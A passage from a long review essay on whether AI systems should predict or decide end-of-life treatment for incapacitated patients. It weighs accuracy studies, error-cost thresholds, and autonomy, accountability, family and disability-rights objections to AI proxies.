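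Pope also proposes using a system for patients who do have relatives, either to resolve conflicts between family members or to help a proxy who does not know what the patient would want. Resolving conflicts might give the system more power than it seems to. If two of Ms P's children wanted dialysis and two did not, and everyone had agreed to follow the prediction, the system would in effect decide.

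For unrepresented patients, Pope asks whether the system should guide the decision-maker, set a default, or be the decision-maker. The argument from need clearly supports guidance, because a committee that knows nothing about a patient has good reason to look at evidence of what he would want. It supports an AI proxy only if decisions would be worse when the committee could overrule the system. That might be true if committees mostly replaced good predictions with their own values, but not if they mostly caught mistakes. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, gives an example of a mistake they might catch, where the system fails to account for a new cancer treatment that has greatly improved the patient's prognosis.

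Brender's example comes from *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025), which also reports a more serious difficulty. Emily Moin, an intensive-care physician in Pennsylvania, expects hospitals to want these systems particularly for unrepresented patients. But nobody will ever learn those patients' true wishes, so nobody could measure how often the system was wrong about them or whether it was biased.

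A hospital could partly check the system by testing it on patients who recover and can state their wishes, giving it only the kind of records it would have for someone with no family. This would show how well the system works with limited records, but not whether people who live alone and have lost touch with everyone want the same things as people with families. Moin's objection also applies to human strangers, since nobody can check a committee's decisions against the wishes of patients without family either.

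### How sure would it have to be?

In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, Ahmad (2025) suggests that developers penalise a system more heavily for wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation than for wrongly predicting that he would accept it. Ahmad observes that the first error may be irreversible, whereas doctors or relatives can still review the decision after the second.

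Suppose the estimated probability that a patient would refuse treatment is *p*, and wrongly withholding treatment is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected harm of withholding is *k*(1 − *p*) and the expected harm of treating is *p*, so withholding is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 90% if wrongly withholding treatment is nine times as bad. In the second case, a system that was 70% sure the patient would refuse should still recommend treatment.

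The patient's records don't contain the value of *k*, so somebody has to choose it. People would choose differently. Someone who dreads months on a ventilator, for example, might think unwanted treatment is the worse error. A patient who appoints an AI proxy could choose *k* herself. For an unrepresented patient, a hospital or regulator would have to set it, so even a system that decides alone would be applying a stranger's judgement about how to treat him.

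### Should it overrule relatives too?

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, want to give an algorithm sole authority even over a patient's family. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Relatives get to decide mainly because they are thought to know the patient best and to be motivated to follow her preferences.
2. An algorithm that draws on her health records, medical research and social media will probably do better on both counts. It will predict her choices more accurately, and it will not be distressed or confuse her wishes with its own.
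3. Her family and doctors should therefore defer to it.

Hubbard and Greenblum would let an algorithm decide only for adults who once had capacity, have neither an agent nor a directive covering their treatment, and have left enough data for the algorithm to infer their values. It would not decide for patients who did not want it to. Its authority would also depend on regulation and a gradual introduction.

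Hubbard and Greenblum support the second premise with indirect evidence. They cite a study in which an algorithm used Facebook "likes" to judge aspects of people's personality. It was more accurate than their friends with 70 likes, their family with 150, and their spouse with 300. But someone could know that a woman is agreeable without knowing whether she would accept dialysis. To connect personality to treatment choices, Hubbard and Greenblum cite a study of men with prostate cancer in which more agreeable men had a lower preference for life support. This shows that the two are related, but not closely enough to predict what one man would choose. They admit that part of their case is speculative.

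One objection is that families have a special claim to decide. Some proponents reply that if family bonds were important enough to block the algorithm, they would also justify overriding a patient who can decide for herself, which is absurd. The comparison is flawed, because overriding an algorithm's estimate of what a patient would decide is much less serious than overriding a decision she has made herself.

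Their proposal also fits poorly with their own standard of substituted judgment, which can apply to the choice of decision-maker as well as to the choice of treatment. Howard and colleagues cite several studies in which most patients wanted their loved ones to decide for them. An opt-out does not help a patient who has never heard of the algorithm. If most people would choose their family, the family should decide unless the patient has asked for something else, which is the exception the argument from consent would allow.

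### What patients, families and doctors would accept

People are much more willing to take advice from these systems than to give them authority. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 1,169 hospital patients, most of whom supported a predictor of patients' choices if it made proxies more accurate. They also interviewed 26 proxies from four hospitals. The five who did not support a predictor had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's choice would not have helped them.

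The human proxies wanted control of the tool even where the patient would have preferred otherwise, but patients disagreed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to appoint an AI proxy, because their spouse may feel entitled to ignore it. However, the sample was small, and clinicians chose whom to approach.

The most direct rejection of AI authority comes from *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a study of 21 members of patient and family advisory councils. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 4.29 to the statement that AI has a role in health care, but only 1.38 to letting it make treatment decisions on its own. Almost all the participants were white, most had degrees, and the question was about treatment in general. Someone who expected to have no one at their bedside might answer differently, as some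 of the Singapore participants did.

The wider public has become warier of medical AI. The Becker's article *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* reports an Ohio State University survey of 1,007 US adults in January 2026, in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The survey also found that people increasingly rely on AI tools for their own health decisions. Perhaps they object less to AI itself than to other people using it on them, though the survey does not establish this.

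The doctors Belanger interviewed mostly opposed an AI proxy. Robert Truog, a physician and bioethicist, could imagine AI giving a proxy some useful information, but he would want his wife or someone else who knew him well to decide for him. Brender thought a system might help families start a conversation, but wondered whether it would add anything to the questions a good doctor already asks. Moin feared that a doctor with 24 critically ill patients to see in a day and a relative who did not want to talk would settle for the AI's prediction. A journalist selected these few experts, so their views do not show what doctors in general think.

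In *Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, researchers asked five chatbots whether a chatbot could serve as a patient's medical surrogate. Four rejected the idea, and the fifth changed the subject. Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist on the team, thought a chatbot might qualify if it conveyed the patient's likely wishes instead of its own opinion. The researchers also asked about withdrawing care from a patient with no designated surrogate. All five chatbots advised against relying on AI alone, and their suggestions included leaving the decision to an ethics committee or the patient's doctors. Goodman insisted that a default surrogate should decide.

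The chatbots' answers are weak evidence about AI proxies because they depend on how developers trained the models to handle sensitive questions. The models, which included ChatGPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

### Where hospital pilots stand

In October 2025, Belanger reported that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, and the pilot she described was still being planned. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who wrote about unequal errors, is developing models at Harborview Medical Center, a public hospital in Seattle in the University of Washington's health system. The models use data the hospital already collects, such as injury severity, medical history, earlier treatment choices and demographic details. Ahmad hopes eventually to add conversations that patients have agreed to record.

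Ahmad's first test would compare the models' predictions with what patients say after they recover, so it can include only patients who survive and regain capacity. Moin adds that people who have been through intensive care may no longer want what they wanted before it. Ahmad wants the predictions to be correct about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives' predictions are in experiments. That accuracy would help patients who have no relatives, but it would not justify overruling a family.

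No patients had enrolled when Belanger wrote, and the university said any launch would first need a multi-stage review. Ahmad hoped to test the models at various sites over the next five years, and thought use with patients could be more than a decade away, if it ever happened. Even then, he wanted the models to serve only as decision aids, with an ethics review whenever someone contested the output. He also warned against chatbots that imitate the patient, perhaps in her own voice, because families might find them too comforting to question.

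Published accounts from 2026 show little progress beyond early feasibility studies. In an outline from January, Pope refers to robot surrogates already in use but names no hospital that uses them.

### Could it manage someone's money?

All of these proposals and pilots concern medical treatment. Hubbard and Greenblum come closest to discussing money when they cite a venture capital firm that appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board in 2014. Unlike the widower in the care home, the firm's partners could presumably look after their own interests.

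Still, the argument from consent applies to him too. While he was well, he could have trained a system on how he wanted to balance his care against his grandchildren's inheritance, and appointed it because he knew his daughter stood to gain from cheap care. Many financial decisions are also easier to supervise than medical ones, since someone could check the care home's bills each month and correct a mistaken payment. But he would be unlikely to get his house back once it was sold, so he might reasonably have let the system pay his bills while requiring a person to approve the sale.

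## The case against any AI proxy

Some critics would reject an AI proxy for Ms P even if it predicted her wishes perfectly. They argue that acting on a correct prediction can still fail to respect her, that software cannot be held responsible for a decision, and that deciding for a relative is part of caring for them. Few of these critics oppose all use of AI with such patients. Several would rather use it earlier, while a person can still make the decision or record it in advance.

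### Can a correct prediction fail to respect someone?

Autonomy means governing oneself, and a person can get everything she wants without it. If a husband makes all his wife's decisions and always happens to choose what she would have chosen, she may be content, but she does not run her own life. Respect for her autonomy therefore depends on how a decision is made as well as on its result. An AI proxy's prediction is not the patient's own decision, and the proxy does not reach it for her reasons. Some critics add that only a person can respect another person. If these claims are true, an AI proxy fails to respect Ms P even when it correctly predicts that she would refuse dialysis.

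Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), who support predictors, accept in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. But they disagree with the ethicist Marco Annoni (2024), who doubts in *It is not about autonomy* that a P4 can help anyone meaningfully respect the autonomy of patients who have already lost capacity.

As Earp and colleagues reconstruct his argument, if a proxy could respect autonomy by acting on an incapacitated patient's presumed values, a doctor could do the same for a patient who still has capacity. The doctor could give her a placebo without telling her, because he reasonably believes she would prefer it. That would clearly violate her autonomy, so acting on a patient's presumed values cannot respect autonomy.

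Earp and colleagues reply that the doctor has deceived someone who could have decided for herself, whereas an unconscious patient cannot currently make a choice that anyone could undermine. They think respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that acting on a patient's inferred values respects her autonomy less than following her directive but more than relying on other people's view of her interests. They add that a stricter view would also condemn emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

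This answers the point about the placebo, but it also means accepting that a prediction is inferior to a choice. Annoni does not want to stop the research either. He thinks developers could justify these tools on the grounds that they can honour a patient's identity or ease the burden on her proxies.

The strict view also counts against human proxies. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German anaesthetists and internists, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. If autonomy is sovereignty, meaning that the patient herself weighs the options and decides, neither an AI predictor nor a daughter acting as proxy can provide it. If autonomy is authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's own preferences, both can help. To object to AI proxies in particular,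 critics need to show that something is wrong with AI's evidence or with the kind of thing it is.

### Evidence about people like her

A P3 infers a patient's choice from statistics about other people, and courts are wary of that kind of evidence. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) uses a standard legal puzzle to show this. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and a somewhat reliable witness says this one belonged to its only competitor. Jane needs to show only that the company more likely than not owned the bus, yet most American courts would not rule in her favor. Raising the figure to 99.9% would not change that. Legal scholars want some evidence about the particular bus that hit her.

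Sharadin then imagines a use of predictors that nobody proposes. A patient's advance directive refuses extensive palliative care in exactly her present condition, but an ethics board overrides it because 99.94% of people with her characteristics would want that care. People can be wrong about their own preferences, so the board may be more likely than her directive to give her what she really wants. She still seems to have a complaint, perhaps because the board has treated her preferences as if her age and education had fixed them, and has ignored her ability to form them for reasons.

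Sharadin is tempted by a different explanation, on which nothing is wrong. Suppose a dinner guest brings wine instead of beer because his host listens to NPR, the US public radio network, and he has read that its listeners tend to prefer wine. She may feel insulted if he tells her only that he knows she listens to NPR, but she has no reason to be if he explains that he was trying to bring something she would like. Using the statistic did not imply that her taste was not her own. Sharadin does not choose between the two explanations, but he thinks anyone troubled by the bus case should also be troubled by predictors.

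E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler defend predictors against this objection in three ways. First, a characteristic can be evidence of what a patient would choose without causing her choice. Second, the law presumes that defendants are not liable unless the evidence shows otherwise, but many of the treatments in question have no agreed default of this kind. Third, the treatment becomes part of the patient's life but the proxy's reasons for choosing it do not, so the proxy can respect her autonomy while relying on facts that she would not have counted as reasons.

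The second reply is good but incomplete, since most hospitals still have a default for resuscitation. The third is less convincing. In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) answers Jardas and his co-authors with an objection that he considers at least as powerful as those they discuss, though perhaps not decisive. People can have preferences about their preferences, including how others should work them out. A woman who spent her career fighting the profiling of welfare claimants might hate being profiled by a hospital, even if it predicted her wishes correctly. Her objection would be a strong reason not to use a predictor for her, but not a reason to refuse one to somebody who wanted it.

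The palliative-care patient may also be complaining for a simpler reason, that the board overruled the decision she made in her directive. Without the directive, she would have much less to complain about. An unrepresented patient may have left nothing except his age, diagnosis and postcode, so a committee that ignored the statistics would have even less to go on. A P4 that quotes a patient's own letters does not rely on bare statistics.

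### The stranger and the husband

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, make the more fundamental claim that only another autonomous agent, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect a patient. They argue that a proxy respects her autonomy by understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, which he knows from his experience with her. Matching her preferences is not enough, in their view, because a decision can match them by chance.

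Suppose a woman would have refused dialysis. In one case, a stranger who knows nothing about her correctly guesses that she would refuse it. In another, her husband of 40 years considers everything she ever told him and wrongly concludes that she would accept it.

If only accuracy matters, the stranger did better. But he did not respect her, because he would have made the same guess about anyone. If Starke and Jox are right, the husband respected her, yet she spends her last months attached to a machine she would have refused. It seems natural to say that the husband did nothing wrong and that things still went badly for her. Neither side's theory explains both parts of that judgement.

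If the stranger instead spends a week reading her letters and gets the answer right because of them, he seems to have treated her with respect, even though he has no relationship with her. His lucky guess lacked this attention to her. A P4 has some of it, in the sense that different letters would have produced a different prediction. It does not care about her, and if respect requires caring, Starke and Jox are right that software cannot provide it. But the woman who would have refused dialysis might reasonably prefer a system that predicted her refusal, even without caring about her, to a loving husband who got it wrong.

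Earp and colleagues similarly argue that if a grandfather would want treatment withheld whenever he had less than a 25% chance of recovering his full faculties, it would help his family to know that, even if they never learned why.

The autonomy argument is weakest against a system that the patient appointed. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who insist that an advance directive is an act and not just evidence about what someone wants. By signing it, a person exercises her authority over her future care. Appointing a proxy is the same kind of act. If Ms P had appointed an AI proxy, clearly understanding what it was, she would have governed herself by doing so, whatever the system lacked. Critics who want to rule out *every* AI proxy therefore need other arguments.

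### What should a proxy predict?

Doctors and families often ask what the patient would say if they could talk to her now. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) suspect that almost every clinical ethicist has asked this too. The philosopher Ben Schwan pointed out that the question is ambiguous, because the choice she would make may not be the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues follow her values, so they would give a patient an intravenous drug that fits her values even if her fear of needles would lead her to refuse it.

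Awkwardly, their answer would let a proxy order the injection in the name of the patient's autonomy once she loses capacity. Before then, she could have refused it, however foolish her doctors thought her, unless the fear itself had taken away her capacity.

Earp and colleagues could reply that an unconscious patient will not feel the needle, so the fear that would have made her refuse is no longer relevant, while her reasons for wanting the drug remain. This is persuasive for a patient in a coma, but much less so for a patient with dementia who panics whenever a nurse comes near her with a syringe.

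Predicting a patient's values also gives more power to whoever interprets them. Somebody has to decide which of her refusals expressed her commitments and which were lapses. Refusing a transfusion on religious grounds and refusing one out of dread may look the same in a medical record. If her husband were her proxy, he would face the same difficulty, but her sister could argue with him. An AI proxy might draw the distinction according to choices that a developer made years earlier for thousands of patients. Predicting what she would actually choose would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes give effect to a fear she wished she did not have.

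### Who answers for the decision?

Later tests can reveal that an AI system misread a scan, but if a proxy refuses dialysis and the patient dies, nothing afterwards will show whether she would have agreed. Starke and Jox argue that someone must therefore take responsibility for the judgement and live with it, which a statistical model cannot do. They also expect relatives and doctors to be tempted to hand the decision over to escape their distress, since "decision making is so much easier if a machine does it for you".

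The developer or the hospital could take responsibility for an AI proxy's decision, and the law may well make one of them liable, but compensation would not explain the decision. If Ms P's son refused dialysis for her, his sister could ask him why. He could tell her what he had weighed, she could remind him of something he had forgotten, and he could change his mind while there was still time. A language model can also state reasons, and Earp and colleagues point out that people can judge whether those reasons are relevant. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the output, and the model has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

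Human proxies do not always answer for their decisions either. A committee that decides for an unrepresented patient may never have to explain its decision to anyone who knew him. If responsibility matters as much as Starke and Jox think, hospitals should already require such committees to record their reasons and let an outsider challenge them.

The argument does give good reason to require an identifiable person who can reject the system's output and must explain the decision. This requirement rules out an AI proxy, because a proxy's output is final. It allows the defaults that Rid and Wendler proposed, provided that someone considers each prediction before it takes effect. It is also largely consistent with the position of Earp and colleagues, who would keep doctors and relatives responsible for the decision.

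A patient who appointed an AI proxy might say she did not need anyone to be accountable to her. Her children might still want an explanation, and the case for an AI proxy by consent depends on whether her choice outweighs their claim to one. People already leave their families directives that give no reasons, but those families at least know who made the decision.

### Deciding as a part of caring

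A daughter who sits with her mother, questions the doctors and decides about dialysis is caring for her, just as if she were feeding her. On this view, giving the decision to a system takes something away from both of them, even if the system decides well. Jonathan Herington and Benzi Kluger, two of the critics Earp and colleagues answer, fear that a P4 would undermine the mutual understanding that shared decisions depend on. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh worries that relatives would feel they had to prove the prediction wrong before anyone would listen to them.

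Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe how this might happen with Ms P. Her children have watched her quality of life decline and believe dialysis will not help her. The algorithm recommends dialysis, partly because of Facebook posts from three years ago, which she wrote before her decline and at a time when, as always, she liked to seem happy in front of her friends. Her children now have to argue against a prediction about their own mother when they are already distressed.

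Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors. They also describe a son who has always obeyed a domineering father and may find it almost impossible to start making decisions for him. Evidence of the father's wishes from a P4 could make this easier. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler add that many patients want their families to decide because they expect their families to know what they want. If the family doesn't know, these patients have less reason to want it to decide.

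But it is only part of the reason, and the rest gives families a good claim to keep the decision when the patient would have wanted them to have it. This claim does not apply to an unrepresented patient, because there is no relationship for a system to damage. It also does not fit every family, since some relatives are estranged from the patient and others, like the widower's daughter, stand to gain from the choice.

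Daus (2025), in the conference talk *Personalised patient preference predictors, being-towards-death, and human autonomy*, argues that relatives would themselves lose an occasion to confront death. He draws on Kierkegaard and Heidegger, who thought that a person who faces the fact that she will die, possibly soon, can see more clearly which of her projects and relationships are worth having. Writing an advance directive makes people face death while they are healthy, and deciding for a dying parent makes them face it on the parent's behalf. If patients could tick a box on a consent form and leave the rest to a P4, both they and their families might avoid the subject and live less deliberately as a result.

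Daus claims only that this *could* happen. Most American adults have no advance directive, so many people already avoid the subject without AI. Answering a P4's questions about ventilators at a check-up might make them think about death more than they do now. It would also be odd to leave a distressed son to decide his mother's treatment because doing so would be good for his character.

### Will advice remain advice?

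Hospitals could try to meet these objections by letting AI advise and leaving the decision to a human, but Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would last. Courts have preferred substituted judgment to best interests where they can apply it, so a clinical team might feel bound by an accurate prediction of the patient's choice. Her family could then find it hard to argue that something else would be better for her. A clear numerical answer is also attractive to people who dread the choice. Starke and Jox think it unrealistic that relatives would be able, or allowed, to disregard a tool that has proved more accurate than they are.

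There is little direct evidence on how often people would give way to an AI proxy. The Singapore study of ACPAgent provides a rough measure. Participants gave way in nine of the 19 decisions (47%) in which the system disagreed with them. These decisions were about their own resuscitation, on which they had more authority than any system. A relative who is unsure what the patient wanted might give way more often. But the sample was tiny, and some participants may have been persuaded by a good argument.

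Self-reports suggest more resistance. The proxies whom Howard and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep control of any such tool. The German doctors surveyed by Benzinger and colleagues were hesitant about preference prediction in general and, according to Earp and colleagues, worried that AI would miss the context of a case and the patient's individuality. But a doctor who is sceptical in a questionnaire may behave differently when making a decision in the middle of the night with a prediction on the screen.

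If the tool is usually right, a sensible relative will usually follow it, so frequent deference would not be a problem in itself. But relatives should resist more often when the tool is wrong. Researchers could test whether they do by asking pairs of relatives about hypothetical illnesses, showing the proxy a prediction that is sometimes deliberately false, and counting how often the proxy switches. If proxies gave up their own correct answer for a false prediction as readily as they gave up a wrong answer for a true one, their veto would offer patients little protection.

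Hospitals could also copy a feature of ACPAgent by asking relatives to write down their own view, with reasons, before they see the prediction. Relatives could still change their minds, but there would be a record of what they knew about the patient before the prediction influenced them. Counselling and the freedom to ignore the tool would probably help less if relatives saw the prediction first.

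### Helping people decide in advance

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people record their own decisions as into predicting them. They accept that a predictor may be useful when a patient has left no guidance, but they want fewer patients in that position. They regard an advance directive as the patient's own act and as better evidence of what she wants than any prediction.

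Existing tools address different obstacles to advance care planning, which means thinking through and recording wishes for future treatment. PREPARE for Your Care, a US website, helps people think through their values and discuss them with relatives and doctors, which saves clinicians' time. The DiAD app simulates possible future states of health and asks users how they would feel about living in them. Other systems store directives where hospitals can find them, or prompt a doctor to raise the subject when a patient reaches a certain age or receives a particular diagnosis.

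A language model could also talk with the person. It could explain a feeding tube in simpler words, point out that two of her instructions conflict, or describe what might follow from each choice. Funer and Hempeler also see a use for prediction here. One proposed algorithm would tell a person what percentage of people like her would want resuscitation if their chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%. Sharadin worried about this kind of statistic, but here the person could use it to prompt her own thinking and could disagree with it.

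A model that helps a patient write down her treatment decisions might nudge her towards certain choices, oversimplify a trade-off or invent medical facts. These faults could do lasting damage, because doctors would later treat the document as her own considered decision. A nurse or doctor could reduce the risk by going through the final version with her.

A more serious difficulty is that advance care planning has a poor record. In a 2021 review that Earp and colleagues cite against relying on it, Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold found no evidence that it affected medical decisions at the end of life or improved how patients and families judged the care. They also found no link with later emergency visits, hospital stays or intensive care. Starke and Jox, by contrast, describe comprehensive planning as amply proven and say it makes substituted judgment more accurate. They cite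 a meta-analysis of programmes in which patients and relatives plan together, but Howard and colleagues reported that talking beforehand does not make relatives better at predicting what patients would want.

Some of this conflict may arise because the studies measured different things. A conversation can leave a couple feeling better prepared without changing what happens in an emergency room six years later. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed but see it as a reason to build better tools. They cite a review of web-based planning programmes, which found that users liked the programmes, learned from them and documented more of their wishes. Those results don't show that patients later received the care they wanted, the outcome on which earlier programmes had disappointing results.

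The Morrison review predates modern chatbots, so it cannot show that planning with AI will fail, but it is a reason not to rely on planning alone. Some people will always fall ill at 26, put the form in a drawer, or meet a situation they never considered. Starke and Jox seem to recognise this, because they have since helped to build and test a preference predictor.

### Helping people decide now

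Other critics would question whether the patient needs a proxy. Many people who cannot make a decision alone can make it with help. In supported decision-making, a friend, a professional or a device helps someone understand the options and express a choice, but that person still decides. Funer and Hempeler list planning websites designed for people with dementia, along with digital visual aids, and suggest that language models could adjust explanations to a person's level of understanding.

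Under the 2023 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model statute that US states can choose to adopt, a person has capacity only if she can communicate a decision, either independently or with help. That help may include "technological assistance" and supported decision-making. She must also understand the decision's nature and consequences, including its main risks and benefits. A patient who cannot speak after a stroke but can answer through a tablet may therefore have capacity, in which case she does not need a proxy. A tool that only predicted her answer would not count as help, because she would not have communicated anything.

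Disability-rights advocates take the argument further by citing Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and governments must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Advocates compare this support to a ramp. If a building has only stairs, the fault lies with the building, and if a man cannot follow a consent form, he needs a better explanation and more time. They consider it discrimination to take the decision away from him because of his disability. In its first General Comment (2014), the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. An AI proxy would be a new form of the practice the committee wants to end, and its low cost might tempt institutions to stop trying to explain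 things.

Many governments that ratified the convention reject the committee's reading and have kept guardianship or something like it. The usual objection is that some people cannot express any choice, however much support they have. The committee says that if serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests. For Ms P, who is too ill to respond to anyone, this comes close to substituted judgment, and a search of her letters or even a prediction could be part of the evidence. The disability-rights case is therefore much stronger against an AI proxy for someone who can still take part in the decision than against using AI as evidence of what someone in a coma would want.

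The widower in the care home is between these two cases. He cannot understand what selling his house would mean when his daughter explains it in terms of fees and equity. A tablet might show him photographs of the house and of the better room, ask in short sentences which matters more to him, and repeat the question whenever he loses track. But the order of the pictures or a cheerful tone could also influence his answer. His daughter, or preferably someone with no stake in the inheritance, could ask him again on other days without the tablet. If his answer changed, dementia alone could explain it, so the change would not prove that the software had influenced him. If he kept giving the same answer and could say something about why, he might be able to make more of the decision than anyone had assumed.

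## How accurately people and AI systems predict a patient's choice

The claim that relatives are wrong about a third of the time comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers recruit pairs of people, usually a patient and the person who would decide for her, while both can still answer questions. They describe an illness that would leave the patient unable to decide and ask her whether she would want a certain treatment. In one scenario, a major stroke has left her in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The researchers ask whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. The relative separately guesses her answer, and accuracy is the share of guesses that match. To test an AI system, researchers give it data about the patient and ask it the same questions.

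How accurately relatives predict a patient's choice depends partly on what they are trying to do. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research in which 78% of proxies, mainly white, educated American women, cared more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. Such proxies may predict poorly because they are choosing what they think is best for the patient rather than what the patient would choose. Relatives are more accurate when researchers tell them to decide as the patient would, make them choose yes or no, and describe more extreme conditions.

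### How well relatives do

The standard estimate is that relatives correctly predict a patient's choice 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006), a review that combined 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about routine care, and no evidence about non-medical choices, such as what a patient would want done with his house.

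Later work has found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that included scenarios of cognitive impairment, gives a median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Accuracy can vary even more within a single study. In one with 60 pairs, it averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario. An average such as 68% therefore reflects the questions asked as much as relatives' ability to predict the answers.

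In the 2006 review, proxies chosen by the patient predicted no more accurately than the next of kin, so choosing a proxy does not seem to improve accuracy. The evidence on discussing the patient's wishes beforehand is mixed. Two small studies from the 1990s linked discussion to better predictions, and in one of them relatives did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But the pooled evidence shows no clear benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which discussion made proxies more willing to guess rather than answer that they did not know, but no more accurate.

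Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that relatives predict less accurately at a real bedside than in studies, because they are frightened and must take in a lot of medical detail. But a real proxy can also ask the doctor questions and consult other family members.

### Proxies' own values

Some of the error comes from proxies' own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 people, which Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Each respondent read about two unconscious 85-year-olds in hospital with a sudden, severe illness. Both patients had depended on others before falling ill, but only one had dementia. Respondents supported life-sustaining treatment in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% of cases with it. Those who would want such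 treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

Even when patients had an advance directive *requesting* life-sustaining treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. This makes the gap harder to justify on the grounds that people with dementia tend to want less treatment. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) had described the same pattern in an NBER working paper, *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*. In that study, 92% of respondents would have followed a request for life-extending care from a patient with only physical impairments, compared with 68% for a patient with dementia. For comfort care requests, the figures were 77% for physical impairments and 89% for dementia. People who had known someone with dementia were the least willing to honour a request to be kept alive.

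The patients were imaginary strangers, and respondents did not know the patients' chances of survival, so the survey cannot show how often real relatives would override a patient's wishes. It does show that people sometimes disregard a wish they know about. Better predictions would not prevent this, since someone who disregards a signed directive can also disregard a prediction.

A proxy who sincerely tries to follow the patient's wishes may still fail. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, proxies believed that they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. The researchers suggest that some errors reflect different attitudes to risk. A man who would choose a dangerous operation for himself may know exactly how much his wife fears disability and still misjudge how much risk she would accept to avoid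 it.

### What an accuracy figure can hide

Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same illness, 80 would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it. A hospital that withholds the treatment from all of them is right 80% of the time, but wrong about every patient who would want it. A model that is right for 80% of each group is also right 80% of the time, but following its predictions would mean treating 16 of the 80 who would refuse and denying treatment to 4 of the 20 who would want it.

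| Method | Correct | Wrongly treated | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for all | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Treat all | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Model | 80 | 16 | 4 |

The model and the blanket refusal make the same number of mistakes, so they are equally accurate. Which is better again depends on *k*, how many times worse it is to withhold treatment wrongly than to give it wrongly. Refusing for everyone does 20*k* units of harm and using the model does 16 + 4*k*, so the model is better whenever *k* is more than 1. If *k* is 9, refusing for everyone does 180 units of harm and using the model does 52. Treating everyone is right for only one patient in five, but it does less harm than either if *k* is more than 16.

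The model is also more reliable when it predicts refusal than when it predicts acceptance. It predicts refusal for 68 patients, and 64 of them (94%) would refuse. It predicts acceptance for 32, and half of them would refuse. A family told only that the model was 80% accurate would put too much faith in a prediction that their mother wanted treatment.

Human proxies' scores can be misleading in the same way. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and proxies about a drug that dissolves blood clots. The proxies predicted the patients' choices correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The proxies identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

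Statisticians correct for chance agreement with kappa, a measure that is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Because so many people said yes, chance alone would produce 95.1% agreement here. The proxies' agreement was 0.9 points higher, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of 0.18. Across all four stroke scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

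The same caution applies to the crude population rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested. It predicted 78.5% of choices correctly, and relatives predicted 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than the usual 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule assumes that nobody wants to be kept alive in a permanent coma. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want this, but the rule cannot identify the others, whereas a relative might know that the patient is one of them.

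### Tests of AI systems

Starke and Jox, who had doubted that anyone could soon build a reliable P4, helped build the first machine-learning preference predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The researchers applied several machine-learning methods to data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing, a sample representative of the population. Average accuracy reached 70.6%.

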